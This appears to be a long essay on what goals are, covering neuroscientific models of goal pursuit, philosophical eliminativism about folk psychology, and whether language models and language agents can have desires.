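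The brain also needs a way to abandon goals, because an unbreakable commitment would be dangerous. Holton and colleagues suggest that the brain monitors how well the current goal is going without constantly reassessing the alternatives. Animals seem to do something like this when they look for food. They leave a patch when it yields less than they have come to expect from their surroundings in general.

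In a study by Holton and colleagues, participants worked step by step towards a goal while its value and the values of the alternatives changed independently. They were more likely to give up their goal when it lost value than when an alternative gained the same amount. They also paid less and less attention to the alternatives, and the most committed participants were the worst at reporting what they had seen of them.

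This result is hard to explain with a simple version of Hommel's competition. In the table of invented scores, the left hand leads by 0.1, so subtracting 0.2 from the left hand's score or adding 0.2 to the right hand's would change the winner equally well. Hommel explains commitment by suggesting that its criteria become part of how people represent themselves, which keeps those criteria constantly active. But a fixed bonus for the current goal would only make both kinds of change less effective, without making a loss count for more than an equal gain elsewhere. To explain the difference, he would have to add that commitment reduces attention to the alternatives.

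Hommel has evidence that choosing and acting are not cleanly separated. Even when people know for certain which response to make, they make it faster if the signal appears on the same side as the response. Other possible targets can also affect a hand movement long after it has begun. These effects concern which way a hand moves within a single action, whereas Holton's participants were deciding whether to abandon a goal. Movements may therefore keep competing while the goal itself is fairly well protected.

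### Goals, strategies and actions in separate loops

O'Reilly's three regions all contribute to the same goal, while *Prefrontal modulation of striatal engagement* (Koszeghy and Passecker, 2026) describes similar circuits arranged in a hierarchy. One loop runs through the bottom of the striatum (the ventral striatum) and selects a goal. A second, through the inner upper part of the striatum, selects a strategy for reaching it, and a third, through the outer upper part, selects the movements.

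For a monkey choosing between two juices, the goal might be to get grape juice, the strategy to look for the green squares that stand for grape, and the action to choose the left side, where the squares are. If the squares moved to the right, the monkey would need a new action but could keep its goal and strategy. The model thus allows for a goal like the one the woman at the table seems to have, which stays the same whichever hand she uses.

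Koszeghy and Passecker propose that the prefrontal cortex changes what the striatum does in two ways. It can signal directly to the neurons that keep an option going, which would switch the animal to another option within milliseconds or seconds. It can also act on small compartments of the striatum that influence dopamine neurons. Over minutes or hours, this changes the connections through which the animal learns. When nothing needs changing, the striatum can keep an option going without much attention. In this model, even pursuing a goal can become automatic, as when a driver follows a familiar route while thinking about something else.

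One experiment recorded activity in all three parts of the striatum while rats chose between two holes. The ventral part was most active at the start of the task. The inner upper part carried the most information about the value of each choice while the rat was choosing. In the outer part, activity that distinguished left from right peaked just before the rat moved. This order fits the hierarchy, but the first signal could have been, for example, general readiness for a reward rather than a goal. Koszeghy and Passecker acknowledge that no experiment has directly isolated the neurons that, on their theory, keep an option active.

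Koszeghy and Passecker also cite two patients who received electrical stimulation of the ventral striatum for depression. About a minute after the current was turned on, one patient said that he was in Cologne, had never seen its cathedral and planned to visit it. He went the day after his operation. The other said she wanted to take up bowling again, which she had enjoyed 12 years earlier. They take these cases as evidence that stimulation can activate specific, complex goals.

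A simpler explanation is that the current made both patients readier to pursue something, and their memories and surroundings supplied the cathedral and the bowling. The men whose midcingulate cortex Parvizi stimulated seem to have filled in the details of a general feeling similarly. The patient in Cologne carried out his plan, so what he had was more like a goal than the urges to move that other surgeons evoked. But there were only two patients, and the report includes no comparison with sham stimulation, so he might have thought of the cathedral without the current.

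### Where goals come from

All these models need something that makes some outcomes worth pursuing. For Byrnes, a set of innate circuits does this. According to Asterisk magazine, he divides the brain into two systems. The learning system, which includes the cortex and the striatum, starts with little useful knowledge and builds a model of the world. The steering system, mainly the hypothalamus and the brainstem, is mostly fixed at birth. It produces reflexes, as well as the rewards and other signals that train the learning system. Squirrels and humans learn such different things partly because their steering systems reward different things.

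Innate circuits cannot contain every concept that people come to care about. A scientist who makes a mistake in front of a colleague she admires may feel ashamed, but evolution could not have wired "admired colleague" into her brainstem. Byrnes proposes that the brain has "Thought Assessors", circuits that learn to predict what the steering system is about to do. An assessor for shame would begin with inputs from many neurons in the learning system, then keep those that helped it predict shame and weaken the rest. In time, just thinking about making a mistake in front of that colleague could set off the innate reaction. Byrnes thinks there may be hundreds or thousands of these assessors.

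Byrnes's theory therefore distinguishes goals from innate drives. Someone who wants to get out of debt has learned what debt is, and her innate drives make the prospect of being free of it attractive. *Active Inference, homeostatic regulation and adaptive behavioural control* also separates goals from drives, though it takes the different view that the brain acts to reduce errors in its predictions. The goal of going to a fancy restaurant comes from hunger or the wish for company, but people can pursue it when they aren't hungry.

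Some of the evidence fits Byrnes's division. A 2023 study found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, where his theory requires a lot of specialised innate machinery. Other researchers have identified circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and prompt mice to seek company. In young songbirds, dopamine neurons respond to how closely a note matches the song of an older bird, so a learned memory can determine what counts as a reward. None of this shows that Thought Assessors exist, and Asterisk describes the theory as "far from validated in its details".

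Apparently pointless goals are harder to explain. Holton and colleagues mention children who spend half an hour building a tower and then happily knock it down, and Saint Simeon Stylites, who lived on a pillar for 36 years. Byrnes can say that play is innately rewarding because it teaches skills, and that social instincts can become attached to religious ideas. Both explanations are plausible, but he also allows for many innate signals that nobody has yet named, so he could explain any goal this way. To test the theory, researchers would have to identify a signal first and then predict what an animal would learn to want.

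### How much of the everyday idea survives

When people say that someone has a goal, they usually assume that she is pursuing one thing, that she will keep pursuing it for a while, and that her actions toward it make sense as a whole. The models differ on how much of this is true.

| Model | One goal at a time? | Does the goal persist? | Do its parts fit together? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hommel | No, many criteria act at once | Only as long as its criteria stay strong | Not necessarily |
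| O'Reilly | Yes, in the recent version | Yes, until success or abandonment | Usually, because the regions settle on a workable combination |
| Koszeghy and Passecker | One goal, with a strategy and an action to serve it | Yes, until changed input favours another | Yes, when each level serves the one above |
| Byrnes | Leaves this open, but many drives act at once | Innate drives are stable, while learned goals can change | Not necessarily, since drives can conflict |

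Experiments could separate some of these views. If Hommel is right, changing one criterion should affect everything a person does, whatever her goal. He cites a study in which people who had repeated a fast speech then worked faster on an unrelated task, as if "fast" had stayed active. Other experiments of this type have failed to replicate, so the evidence is weak. If O'Reilly is right, replacing the outcome held in the frontal cortex should redirect all of a person's behaviour until she reaches or gives up on the new goal. Moving the FC2 bump does something like this to a fly's course, but nobody has done it with a human goal.

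Byrnes's theory is compatible with either result, because it explains why an outcome attracts someone but not how they keep pursuing it. It predicts that changing an innate signal will change what an animal learns to want. The change might be slow for a familiar goal, because the assessors would first have to learn new predictions.

The models also explain the patient with abulia differently. In O'Reilly's model, she might still represent the drink and know how to reach it while her basal ganglia fail to let the plan through. She would then want the drink in one sense but not have it as an active goal. In Hommel's, her thirst might be too weak a criterion to make any event file win until the cup in her hand activates the one for drinking. In both models the process can stop partway, so the question of whether she "really" had the goal may not have a yes-or-no answer.

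## The argument that goals are folk psychology with no counterpart in the brain

None of these models contains anything that quite matches the everyday idea of a goal, and Hommel's openly revises it. Eliminativists draw a more drastic conclusion from mismatches like these. People once blamed witches for failed harvests and later decided that there were no witches, and eliminativists expect beliefs, desires and goals to go the same way. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

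1. Folk psychology is a theory, and it explains behaviour by positing beliefs, desires and goals.
2. According to this theory, they are discrete, stable inner states that cause behaviour.
3. The brain contains no such states.
4. Therefore, beliefs, desires and goals do not exist.

Most philosophers in this debate write about beliefs, desires or intentions. The argument also applies to goals, because wanting a drink and intending to get one both involve an outcome that is supposed to guide action.

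### Is folk psychology a theory?

The philosopher Paul Churchland made the best-known case for eliminativism in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes* (1981). He argues that people predict one another's behavior using rough laws that they seldom state. One such law covers the woman reaching for the cup. If someone wants an outcome, believes a certain action will bring it about and can perform that action, she will perform it, unless she has conflicting desires or prefers another way of getting what she wants.

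Churchland compares this psychological law with the physical law that a body of mass m under a net force f accelerates at f/m. The psychological law works for any outcome and action because it relies on logic to connect what the woman wants with what she believes, just as the physical law works for any mass and force because it relies on arithmetic.

Churchland gives several reasons to suspect that folk psychology is a false theory. It explains almost nothing about mental illness, sleep, memory or how someone catches a ball on the run. It also explains learning poorly. If learning means storing and manipulating beliefs, it is unclear how babies and animals learn to form beliefs in the first place.

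Churchland also thinks the history of folk psychology counts against it. People used to explain the wind by its anger and the sea by its fury, but they gradually gave up such explanations for everything except humans and other higher animals. Even in these cases, he thinks, people today explain behaviour hardly better than Sophocles did. Meanwhile, physics, chemistry, biology and neuroscience have grown into a connected account of human beings that has no place for beliefs and desires. He concludes only that folk psychology is a serious candidate for elimination.

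The list of failures is the least convincing part of this case. Nobody explains sleep by what the sleeper is trying to achieve, so sleep is outside the range of things folk psychology is meant to explain. Folk psychology's isolation from neuroscience was a stronger point in 1981, before neuroscientists could change a fly's goal, although they have done nothing like this with a human desire.

Whether folk psychology has stagnated depends on whether scientific work that uses its concepts counts as folk psychology. Psychologists can now distinguish a rat that presses a lever for food from one that presses out of habit, which Sophocles could not have done. Many writers would still call their explanation of the first rat folk psychology, because it refers to what the rat wants. Hochstein disagrees in *When does 'Folk Psychology' Count as Folk Psychological?*. Nobody calls modern physics folk physics,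 even though physicists took the word "time" from ordinary speech and dropped its everyday implication that two events either happen at the same moment or don't.

Psychologists have also changed the words they borrowed. Hochstein's example is the Theory of Planned Behaviour, which predicts what people will do from their intentions, social norms, their circumstances and how much control they think they have. When people predict each other's behaviour in daily life, they tend to ignore circumstances.

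Hochstein concludes that vocabulary cannot distinguish folk from scientific psychology in a principled way. He instead distinguishes between uses of the words, and counts a use as scientific if theory and experiment inform it. By that standard, "goal" is a scientific term in a devaluation experiment. It would remain one even if the theory behind the experiment turned out to be false, just as Newtonian mechanics did not become folk physics when physicists replaced it.

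He also warns that dismissing such work as folk psychology would waste useful data. A neuroscientist who is told that a frog "believes" any small, dark, darting object is food knows which stimuli to try, and research on motion-sensitive neurons in frogs has relied on such information. This limits what follows from premise 1, because faults in everyday psychology do not automatically discredit the goals in psychologists' theories. But Hochstein does not claim that neuroscience will vindicate those goals.

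Bogdan rejects the premise, arguing that commonsense psychology is a social practice for gathering and sharing information about other people, not a primitive theory of the mind. But a practice can depend on facts. Someone who tells the host that the woman wants a drink is passing on information that may be wrong.

Another objection is that folk psychology describes how a rational agent ought to think, and no discovery about brains could refute an ideal. Churchland replies that folk psychology's laws rely on logic as the gas laws rely on arithmetic, and nobody thinks the gas laws describe an ideal. Some of folk psychology's laws also describe reactions that people don't admire. For example, someone who desperately wants something and learns that she can't have it will usually be shattered.

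Premise 1 therefore seems acceptable if "theory" means a set of assumptions that people use to explain behaviour and that could be wrong. The argument depends much more on what those assumptions are.

### What people assume when they explain an action

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, give the fullest defence of premise 2. They think people treat beliefs and desires as separate states, each with its own content and effects. For example, people find it sensible to say that Henry woke from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys were in the refrigerator.

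Their example about desire is more relevant to goals. Alice wants to send some email and to talk to her research assistant, and she believes she can do both at her office. She goes there. Ramsey and colleagues say people assume there is a fact about whether she went for the email, the assistant or both. Her wish to send email may have played no part this time, even though she would have gone because of it if she had not wanted to see the assistant. This makes sense only if one desire can cause her to go without the other contributing.

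A devaluation test could not show which desire was making Alice go to the office. Suppose a colleague told her that the assistant was at home and she went anyway. The email might have been her reason all along, or it might have become her reason only when she heard this. To tell which, an experimenter would need to know what had happened in her brain before she heard the news.

In *No Intentions in the Brain*, Kalis (2019) denies that everyday talk about intentions commits anyone to the existence of corresponding brain states. People use the word "intend" for many purposes, including blame. In a study by Joshua Knobe, people said that someone intended a side effect of his action when it harmed the environment, but not when it helped. People also don't treat intentions as events inside the head, since, as the philosopher Gilbert Ryle pointed out, nobody reports having performed five quick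 acts of will before lunch.

Kalis traces the idea that an intention is a discrete inner cause to two academic sources. One is Donald Davidson's theory that the reason for which someone acts is the one that caused the action. The other is functionalism, the view that what makes something a particular mental state is the role it plays in the whole system.

Kalis proposes an alternative, taken from Ludwig Wittgenstein, in which the claim that Charles intends to go to a party next week is true if his life shows a certain pattern. He buys a present, keeps the evening free, looks forward to the party and tells friends who ask that he is coming. No single item is essential, and the pattern stretches over days and includes much that happens outside his brain. If he keeps saying he will go but prepares nothing and repeatedly forgets about the party, there may be no fact about whether he intends to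 go.

The pattern exists whether or not anyone notices it, so Charles's intention is not merely the observer's invention. But having an intention is more like having a quick temper than having a car, so a neuroscientist who found no intention in Charles's brain would not have shown that he lacks one.

This fits the survey in which members of the public hardly mentioned beliefs when describing intentional actions. Alice's case is harder for Kalis. Her wish to send email and her wish to see her assistant would each produce a pattern of preparations and remarks. Both patterns would be present on the day she went, so we could not tell from them which wish led her to go. Davidson developed his theory because of cases like this, in which someone has several reasons but acts on only one.

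Kalis holds that people cause their actions and that intentions cause nothing. She admits that causation by people is as contested as causation by mental states. Premise 2 is probably true of some everyday explanations, such as "she went because she wanted to see him", and false of others, such as "he intends to be rich one day".

### Everyday categories and brain regions

In *Folk psychological and neurocognitive ontologies*, Dewhurst reaches a similar conclusion because mental abilities are hard to match to parts of the brain. The left posterior lateral fusiform, a region towards the back of the brain, is active when people read words, categorise animals by appearance, and process what they see or touch, so it doesn't fit the one-to-one match between abilities and regions that neuroscientists have often hoped to find. Cathy Price and Karl Friston proposed calling its function "sensorimotor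 integration", a category that nobody uses in daily life.

Another group analysed many brain-imaging studies and found that response selection had its own pattern of activity. They could not clearly separate working memory, response inhibition and cognitive control from one another, and suggested the three might be a single function.

Dewhurst thinks that folk psychology describes whole people rather than the parts of their brains, so results like these do not count against it. On this view, saying that someone believes something means that she is likely to act as if it were true, and leaves open what happens in her head. Neuroscientists can therefore drop everyday categories that do not fit the brain (a "partial eliminativism") while everyone else keeps using them. Dewhurst's position resembles goal reductionism in the debate about AI.

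Dewhurst says that folk psychology is in principle safe from scientific refutation as long as people continue to behave in the right ways, but Churchland had already attacked this kind of defence with an example from alchemy. Alchemists believed that a spirit called "mercury" made metals shine and melt. Faced with modern chemistry, an alchemist could have replied that "ensouled by mercury" means disposed to shine, melt and combine with certain other substances, whatever the metal is made of. That reply would have protected alchemy from refutation, but alchemy would still have been a terrible theory. Dewhurst therefore needs some reason to think that talk of goals picks out better patterns than talk of alchemical spirits did.

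### Goals as patterns that support prediction

Dennett's reason is that people can predict a great deal from the intentional stance. The observer works out what an agent ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, then predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. On Dennett's view, if this method predicts something's behaviour reliably and in detail, that thing really has beliefs and desires. They are real patterns in its behaviour, which an observer would miss by looking only at the physical details.

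*The Physical Mandate for Belief-Goal Psychology* (McGregor and Chrisley, 2020) discusses Dennett's best-known example. Mrs Gardner answers the telephone and repeats aloud that her caller will be home within the hour, is bringing the boss to dinner and will pick up some wine. A human who overhears her predicts that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle. A Martian with unlimited knowledge of physics makes the same prediction by calculating the movements of everything involved, including a near collision on the way. The human's success looks like magic to the Martian. Dennett concludes that the Martian has missed something real.

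McGregor and Chrisley object that Dennett's account is circular, because it explains the intentional stance in terms of beliefs and desires and then explains having beliefs in terms of the intentional stance. They also argue that the Martian's surprise at a human's prediction is not evidence that the thing predicted has beliefs. A human who sees that nothing will stop a rock from rolling down a slope can predict that it will cross a line painted halfway down. A Martian who had to calculate every bounce would be just as amazed by this prediction, although the rock has no beliefs.

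They try to avoid the circle by imagining a scientist who understands physics but has no concept of a mind. She studies a blob one centimetre across. On each trial, a machine releases a ball at the top of a rugged slope, and within five seconds the ball drops from one of two chutes ten centimetres apart. The blob starts at the same place each time and never exceeds a certain speed. In more than 90 per cent of trials, it reaches the spot under the correct chute within five seconds.

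The scientist wants to predict where the blob will be after three seconds. She can't calculate this from its starting state because she doesn't know how it works, but she knows where it will probably end up and how fast it can travel. To get there in time, it must already be on the correct side after three seconds. She is using a later event to predict an earlier one, as people do when they use goals.

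McGregor and Chrisley support this with a calculation. Suppose that half of all releases are "left" releases, which send the ball left 99 per cent of the time. The blob ends up under the same chute as the ball in 90 per cent of trials, and it can't reach the left chute if it goes right. The blob can go right after a "left" release only if it fails to match the ball, which happens in at most 10 per cent of all trials, or if the ball itself comes out on the right, which happens in at most 1 per cent. "Left" releases make up 50 per cent of all trials, so the blob goes left after a "left" release in at least 50 − 11 = 39 per cent of them. The scientist can therefore expect the blob to go left after at least 39/50, or 78 per cent, of "left" releases.

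So far the scientist needs only something like a goal, but a further experiment gives her a reason to add something like a belief. The slope is inside a lead-lined box, which closes soon after the ball starts to roll. The scientist then turns on a magnetic field inside the box, which diverts the ball from the first chute to the second. No information about this change can reach the blob in time to affect its movement, so she should predict that it will go to the first chute, as it would have without the field. The blob behaves as if it wanted to be under the ball and falsely believed that the ball would come out of the first chute.

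This gives Dewhurst a partial answer to the comparison with alchemy. By describing the blob in terms of goals and beliefs, the scientist can make a risky prediction about an unusual case and check it. The redefined spirit of mercury is only a list of properties that alchemists already knew metals had. McGregor and Chrisley also specify when talk of goals is unnecessary. If the direction in which the ball left the machine always determined its chute, the scientist could predict the blob's movements from that direction without mentioning where it ends up.

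However, they deliberately take no position on whether the blob contains a goal or a belief. Braitenberg's vehicle would probably qualify too, at least for someone without its wiring diagram, since it would drive towards a reflection of the lamp as if it believed the lamp was there. The blob must contain something more complicated, because it has to use the ball's first movements to forecast where it will land. Successfully predicting a system's behaviour can therefore justify attributing a goal to it, and sometimes shows that the system must contain certain information, but does not show how the system stores or uses that information.

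### Does the brain lack discrete states?

Ramsey and colleagues approach premise 3 through connectionist networks, which consist of simple units joined by connections of varying strength. In one older kind of model, each remembered fact has its own node, so a researcher can delete one fact without affecting the others. In the networks Ramsey and colleagues discuss, many facts share the same connections. No part of such a network is the belief that the keys are in the refrigerator or could be Alice's idle wish to send email.

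They claim only that if the brain works like this, there are no beliefs or desires, and they think it is too early to say whether it does. As they point out, someone who is certain that people have beliefs can instead conclude that the brain is not such a network. *Folk Psychology, Eliminativism, and the Present State of Connectionism* (2021) counts Churchland among those who share their view of what connectionism implies.

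Two states can share the same cells and still be separate, because each can be a different pattern of activity across those cells, like the fly's goal direction. The argument is more persuasive about memories stored in the strengths of connections, which are Ramsey and colleagues' target. It may therefore be a bigger problem for a long-term ambition that someone is not thinking about than for the goal she is pursuing at the moment.

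The most detailed case for premise 3 concerns intentions. Uithol, Burnston and Haselager (2014), in *Why we may not find intentions in the brain*, begin with the standard picture, in which intentions do not depend on context. The intention to eat an apple, for example, is the same today as it was last week, whatever the apple looks like. Intentions are also discrete in this picture, meaning that each has a definite content and effect and remains the same state until the action is over.

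If such states exist, neuroscientists should be able to agree roughly on where and when they occur, but they have not agreed. One study linked intentions to an area on the inner surface of the frontal lobe. Another found them further forward and also on the outer surface, and a third linked the intention to speak to Broca's area and parietal regions. Benjamin Libet recorded brain activity about 300 milliseconds before people reported deciding to move. In a later study, scans taken up to ten seconds before the reported decision could be used to predict which finger people would move.

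Uithol and colleagues then turn to the lateral prefrontal cortex, on the outer side of the frontal lobe, where they think intentions are most likely to be. Its front part seems to handle plans that stretch over time, such as returning to a task after an interruption. They rely heavily on a study by Joaquín Fuster and colleagues, who taught monkeys to use a tone to choose which colour to press on a screen. Fuster's team recorded more than 300 prefrontal neurons. Some responded only to the tone or only to the colour, but many became more active in the gap between the two, as if linking them.

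The linking neurons are the best candidates for an intention such as "I will press red". But their activity changed before the monkey acted. Some fired only at certain stages of the task, and the timing varied between neurons. Anyone who thinks these neurons hold a fixed intention would have to say that these changes have no effect.

Imaging studies suggest that this part of the brain is also sensitive to context. In one, the front of the lateral prefrontal cortex was more active when people had to remember verbal and spatial information that was presented together than when it was presented separately. In another, an area at the front left was more active when people had to recall more specific details of what they had seen. If plans became more abstract towards the front of the brain, such details should matter less there.

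One apparent counterexample is a study by John-Dylan Haynes and colleagues, who asked people to decide freely whether to add or subtract two numbers. The researchers could predict the choice with 71 per cent accuracy from activity recorded in the medial prefrontal cortex before the numbers appeared. Uithol and colleagues reply that any two options will produce some difference in brain activity, particularly when the experiment removes everything else that might influence the choice. To show that the difference reflects a discrete intention, researchers would have to vary the context and show that the same state still causes the same action.

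They also cite a model by Aaron Schurger and colleagues of people told to move whenever they like. In the model, random activity rises and falls until it happens to cross a threshold, and then the movement begins. An observer would see a clear signal before each movement and might take it for an earlier decision, but nothing in the model changes abruptly until activity crosses the threshold.

This is good evidence against a neuron that switches on with an intention and stays on until the action is finished, but weaker evidence against a stable state of a population of neurons. A population can carry the same information while individual cells start and stop firing, and brain scans that average over a region could miss that information. Uithol and colleagues also looked in one region, while O'Reilly's model places the desired outcome in another, the orbitofrontal cortex.

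The fly's goal signal nearly passes the test that Uithol and colleagues set, since it held steady when the landmark moved and still controlled the fly's course. Premise 3 is therefore false if it is about all brains and all goals, although even this signal depends on context in one respect, which is how each fly's compass is aligned.

Premise 3 remains plausible for human intentions. Researchers could learn different things about a video from the volunteer RD's parietal neurons depending on his task. Nobody has found a human brain state that stays the same across contexts and produces one intended outcome, or run an experiment on people as decisive as the one on flies.

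### Elimination, reduction and revision

Even if all three premises are true, it does not follow that people have no goals, because a theory can be wrong about something that exists. Ptolemy was badly wrong about the planets, but as Ramsey and colleagues remark, it would be a joke to say that Copernicus showed there weren't any planets. The history of heat includes examples of three ways a new theory can affect an old idea.

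| | What happened in the study of heat | What the equivalent would be for goals |
|---|---|---|
| Elimination | Scientists decided that caloric, an elastic fluid that they had used to explain heat, did not exist | Nothing about people is close enough to a goal to deserve the name |
| Reduction | They identified temperature with the average kinetic energy of molecules | Having a goal turns out to be one particular kind of brain state or process |
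| Revision | They kept the idea of heat but stopped thinking of it as a substance | People have goals, but were wrong about what having one involves |

Scientists could have said that caloric was really the motion of molecules and that earlier researchers had been mistaken about its properties, but moving molecules seemed too different from the fluid that caloric was supposed to be. Ramsey and colleagues know of no general rule for deciding how much difference is too much, and call it a matter of judgement.

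The eliminativist therefore needs a fourth premise, that a goal without a discrete, stable inner state is as different from the everyday idea of a goal as moving molecules are from a fluid. Uithol and colleagues' account of action makes this hard to believe. They describe someone looking for the right spaghetti in a supermarket. Her brain has to order many smaller tasks, ignore distractions and adjust when something goes wrong, so that she ends up with the spaghetti. They think many interacting processes do this, with no intention controlling them. But she is still disposed to bring about a particular future state, and information about that state helps to steer her. Most people would be surprised to learn how this works, but they would not conclude that she had never been trying to buy spaghetti.

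The premises therefore support revising the general concept of a goal. They support eliminating only a much narrower concept, that of a context-free intention at the top of a hierarchy that sets everything below it in motion. Like caloric, such an intention may well turn out not to exist, and neuroscientists could drop the concept. Uithol and colleagues recommend this, although they allow that descriptions using discrete states can still be useful as a rough guide. Premise 3, if true, also rules out the simplest kind of reduction, in which each goal is one discrete brain state.

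One revision may be to split a concept in two. People once failed to distinguish heat from temperature, although warming a bath takes far more heat than boiling a cup of water. Reber's patients suggest that "desire" may need to be split too. If what people say they want and what they work for depend on different states, "does she still want the crisps?" could have two correct answers.

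## What theories of desire require of a machine

The right account of human goals will also determine what a machine needs in order to have one. If Dewhurst is right, saying that a person has a goal only describes how they are likely to act, so lacking an internal goal state would not by itself rule out a machine's having goals. If human goals are mechanisms in which information about an outcome helps to steer action, a machine has goals if it contains a mechanism of the same functional kind, unless living tissue matters in itself. If the eliminativists are right that people have no goals, it would be strange to find them in machines.

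### Where the inference can fail

The argument from useful descriptions removes one reason to deny that machines have goals, but a machine's behaviour still has to fit the description. A chatbot that writes "I can't wait for the party" shows only a small part of the pattern that, on Kalis's account, makes it true that Charles intends to go.

List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, answers the objection that a computer can't have goals, however it behaves, because it is only a mechanism. He cites Dennett's remark that a person is made of roughly a hundred trillion cells, each a mindless mechanism. If mindless parts don't prevent people from being agents, they can't by themselves prevent an AI system from being one.

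The argument from mechanisms depends on how closely two mechanisms have to match. Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, compares this to eyesight. Vertebrate eyes detect light with one type of cell, while some invertebrates use another type with the opposite electrical response. A biologist who studies vertebrate vision would call the first type essential, but one who studies vision in all animals would not.

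If a goal mechanism has to include dopamine and basal ganglia, as in O'Reilly's model, a computer could have one only by simulating a brain. If it only has to combine stored information about an outcome with the outcome's present value, many kinds of program could have one. The broader definition seems better, because psychologists already call a rat's action goal-directed based on a devaluation test, without examining the rat's brain cells.

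One could also hold that biology matters in itself. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe biological naturalism, the view that consciousness depends on detailed properties of living, metabolising systems that would be very hard to reproduce in a silicon chip. This would rule out machine goals only if goals had to be conscious, and Hommel's definition doesn't require awareness. A critic could argue instead that goals come from bodily needs such as hunger and thirst, as in Byrnes's theory, and that computers have no such needs. But in that theory the innate circuits matter because of the signals they send to the learning system, and engineers can train a program with their own signals.

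### What each theory implies

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) ask in *AI Wellbeing* what each of the main theories of belief and desire implies about "language agents". A language agent is built around a language model, a neural network that learns to predict the next word, or part of a word, in a text. The rest of the agent is a program that stores observations, goals and plans as ordinary sentences and gives the model the relevant ones when it has to choose an action.

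Their main example comes from Smallville, a simulated village that Park and colleagues built in 2023. One agent's initial description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The agent met every other resident, invited them, asked what they wanted to do at the party and included their answers in its plans.

Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) are more cautious. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, they consider language models and the chatbots built on them, mainly in light of interpretationism and representationalism. The other chatbot entries in this table extend their reasoning.

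| Theory | What a desire requires | Chatbot | Language agent with a stored goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow dispositionalism | Being disposed to act in ways that would bring the outcome about if one's beliefs were true | Open, because its behaviour may be too unstable | Yes |
| Wide dispositionalism | The same, plus dispositions to have conscious experiences | At most a borderline case if it is not conscious | A borderline case if it is not conscious |
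| Pure interpretationism | Behaviour that makes sense in the light of the desire | Open, for the same reason | Yes |
| Supplemented interpretationism | The same, plus further conditions, such as that the desire explains the behaviour better than a physical description does | Open | Yes |
| Representationalism | An internal state that represents the outcome and has the right effects | Open, though it does have internal representations | Yes |
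| Psychofunctionalism | A state with the same role that desires have in human psychology | Probably not | Probably not |

The party planner easily passes the first test, but so do much simpler systems. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept that, under narrow dispositionalism, a basic reinforcement learning program could have beliefs if it responded to changes around it in ways that promoted its goal.

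The strictest view that involves consciousness is the hedonic theory, on which wanting something to be true means being disposed to feel pleasure when it seems true. An unconscious machine would then have no desires. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini object that someone could act purely out of duty, without pleasure. They add that people could plausibly know what visiting aliens believed and wanted while still wondering whether the aliens were conscious. Carruthers and others distinguish goal states from desires that involve pleasure, so a machine could still have goals even if the hedonic theory is right about desire.

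Representationalists judge whether a system has desires by its internal states. The philosopher Jerry Fodor required beliefs and desires to be states that have content, have causal powers, and largely obey the generalisations of everyday psychology. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think the sentences in a language agent's files meet all three conditions. They remark that the inner language of these agents "is English", a reference to Fodor's view that people think in an inner code resembling a language.

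A stored sentence isn't enough, though. People with goal neglect can repeat an instruction that has no effect on what they do. But this problem is much easier to test for in a language agent than in a person, because an experimenter could delete the sentence about the party and see whether the invitations stop.

A chatbot without such files would need a representation in the network itself. Goldstein and Levinstein's best evidence that networks have representations comes from Othello-GPT. Li and colleagues trained this model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without describing the board or the rules. They then trained probes to predict from the model's internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, and the probes were wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time. When the researchers changed the activity that represented the board, the model's predicted moves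 changed to fit the new position.

This is good evidence that the model uses a representation of the current state of the game, but not that it represents an outcome to bring about. Training rewarded the network for predicting moves, so it could represent the board perfectly without being disposed to win. Goldstein and Levinstein likewise think the case for representations is strong but the case for desires is unsettled. They expect the question to be easier for representationalists to settle than for interpretationists, because researchers have complete access to a model's internal workings.

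Psychofunctionalists define mental states by the roles that science finds for them in human minds. Shevlin cites one such account of belief, in which evidence against a belief makes people feel bad and beliefs grow stronger if left alone. He thinks language models are unlikely to meet such criteria. Critics call psychofunctionalism chauvinistic because it treats quirks of the human mind as requirements for having a mind.

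The philosopher Patrick Butlin makes another strict proposal, which Millière and Buckner report. He counts a system as an agent if it can learn to choose outputs that help it achieve a goal over several steps. To have desires, it must also use its goals in practical reasoning and have learned a coherent set of them. Most language agents arguably meet the first standard but not the second, since their designers specify their goals. But volunteers in psychology experiments also get their goals from someone else, and experimenters used a laser to give the fly its goal. A system can have a goal whatever the goal's source, though the source matters to whether the goal expresses the system's own values.

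### Goals for thermostats

If a theory so easily implies that language agents have desires, it may imply that almost anything does. On pure interpretationism, a system has a desire if an observer can interpret it as having one. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini acknowledge that, on some versions, even thermometers would have beliefs and desires. The problem is clearer with a thermostat, because it also acts. An observer might say that it turns on the heating because it wants the room at 20 degrees and believes the room is colder.

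Supplemented interpretationism avoids this by adding conditions. Dennett requires that attributing beliefs and desires to a system explain it better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact does. A thermostat fails this test, because "it turns the heating on below 20 degrees" explains just as much.

But which explanation is better can depend on what the observer knows. Attributing a goal to Braitenberg's vehicle helps someone predict it only until they see the wiring diagram, and the vehicle surely doesn't lose a goal then. List avoids this problem by treating a successful explanation as evidence that a system is an agent, not as what makes it one, just as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive but isn't what makes them able to. On this view, the wiring diagram can show that the observer was wrong to attribute a goal. But interpretation then no longer settles whether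 a system is an agent, so facts about how the system works also matter.

A chess computer is a harder case, because assuming it is trying to win predicts its moves well, and few people could predict them from its code. Shevlin replies that its belief-like states concern only one game, whereas a language model's cover almost everything people write about and can combine to produce new ideas. He suggests treating belief as a matter of degree along several dimensions. This distinguishes the two systems' beliefs but gives little reason to deny the chess computer a goal, since a creature that knows about very few things could still pursue one of them. A better reason for doubt is that winning can't lose its value for an ordinary chess program during its games, the way food can for the rat. Someone would have to rewrite the program to change that.

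### Does a mechanistic description leave room for goals?

Shevlin divides views about the minds of AI systems into three frameworks. On the first, language models are mindless machines, so attributing mental states to them is both false and inappropriate. On the second, they are mere roleplayers, and people can usefully talk about their goals the way they talk about the goals of a character in a novel. On the third, they are minimal cognitive agents, which may really have beliefs, desires and intentions, though perhaps little else.

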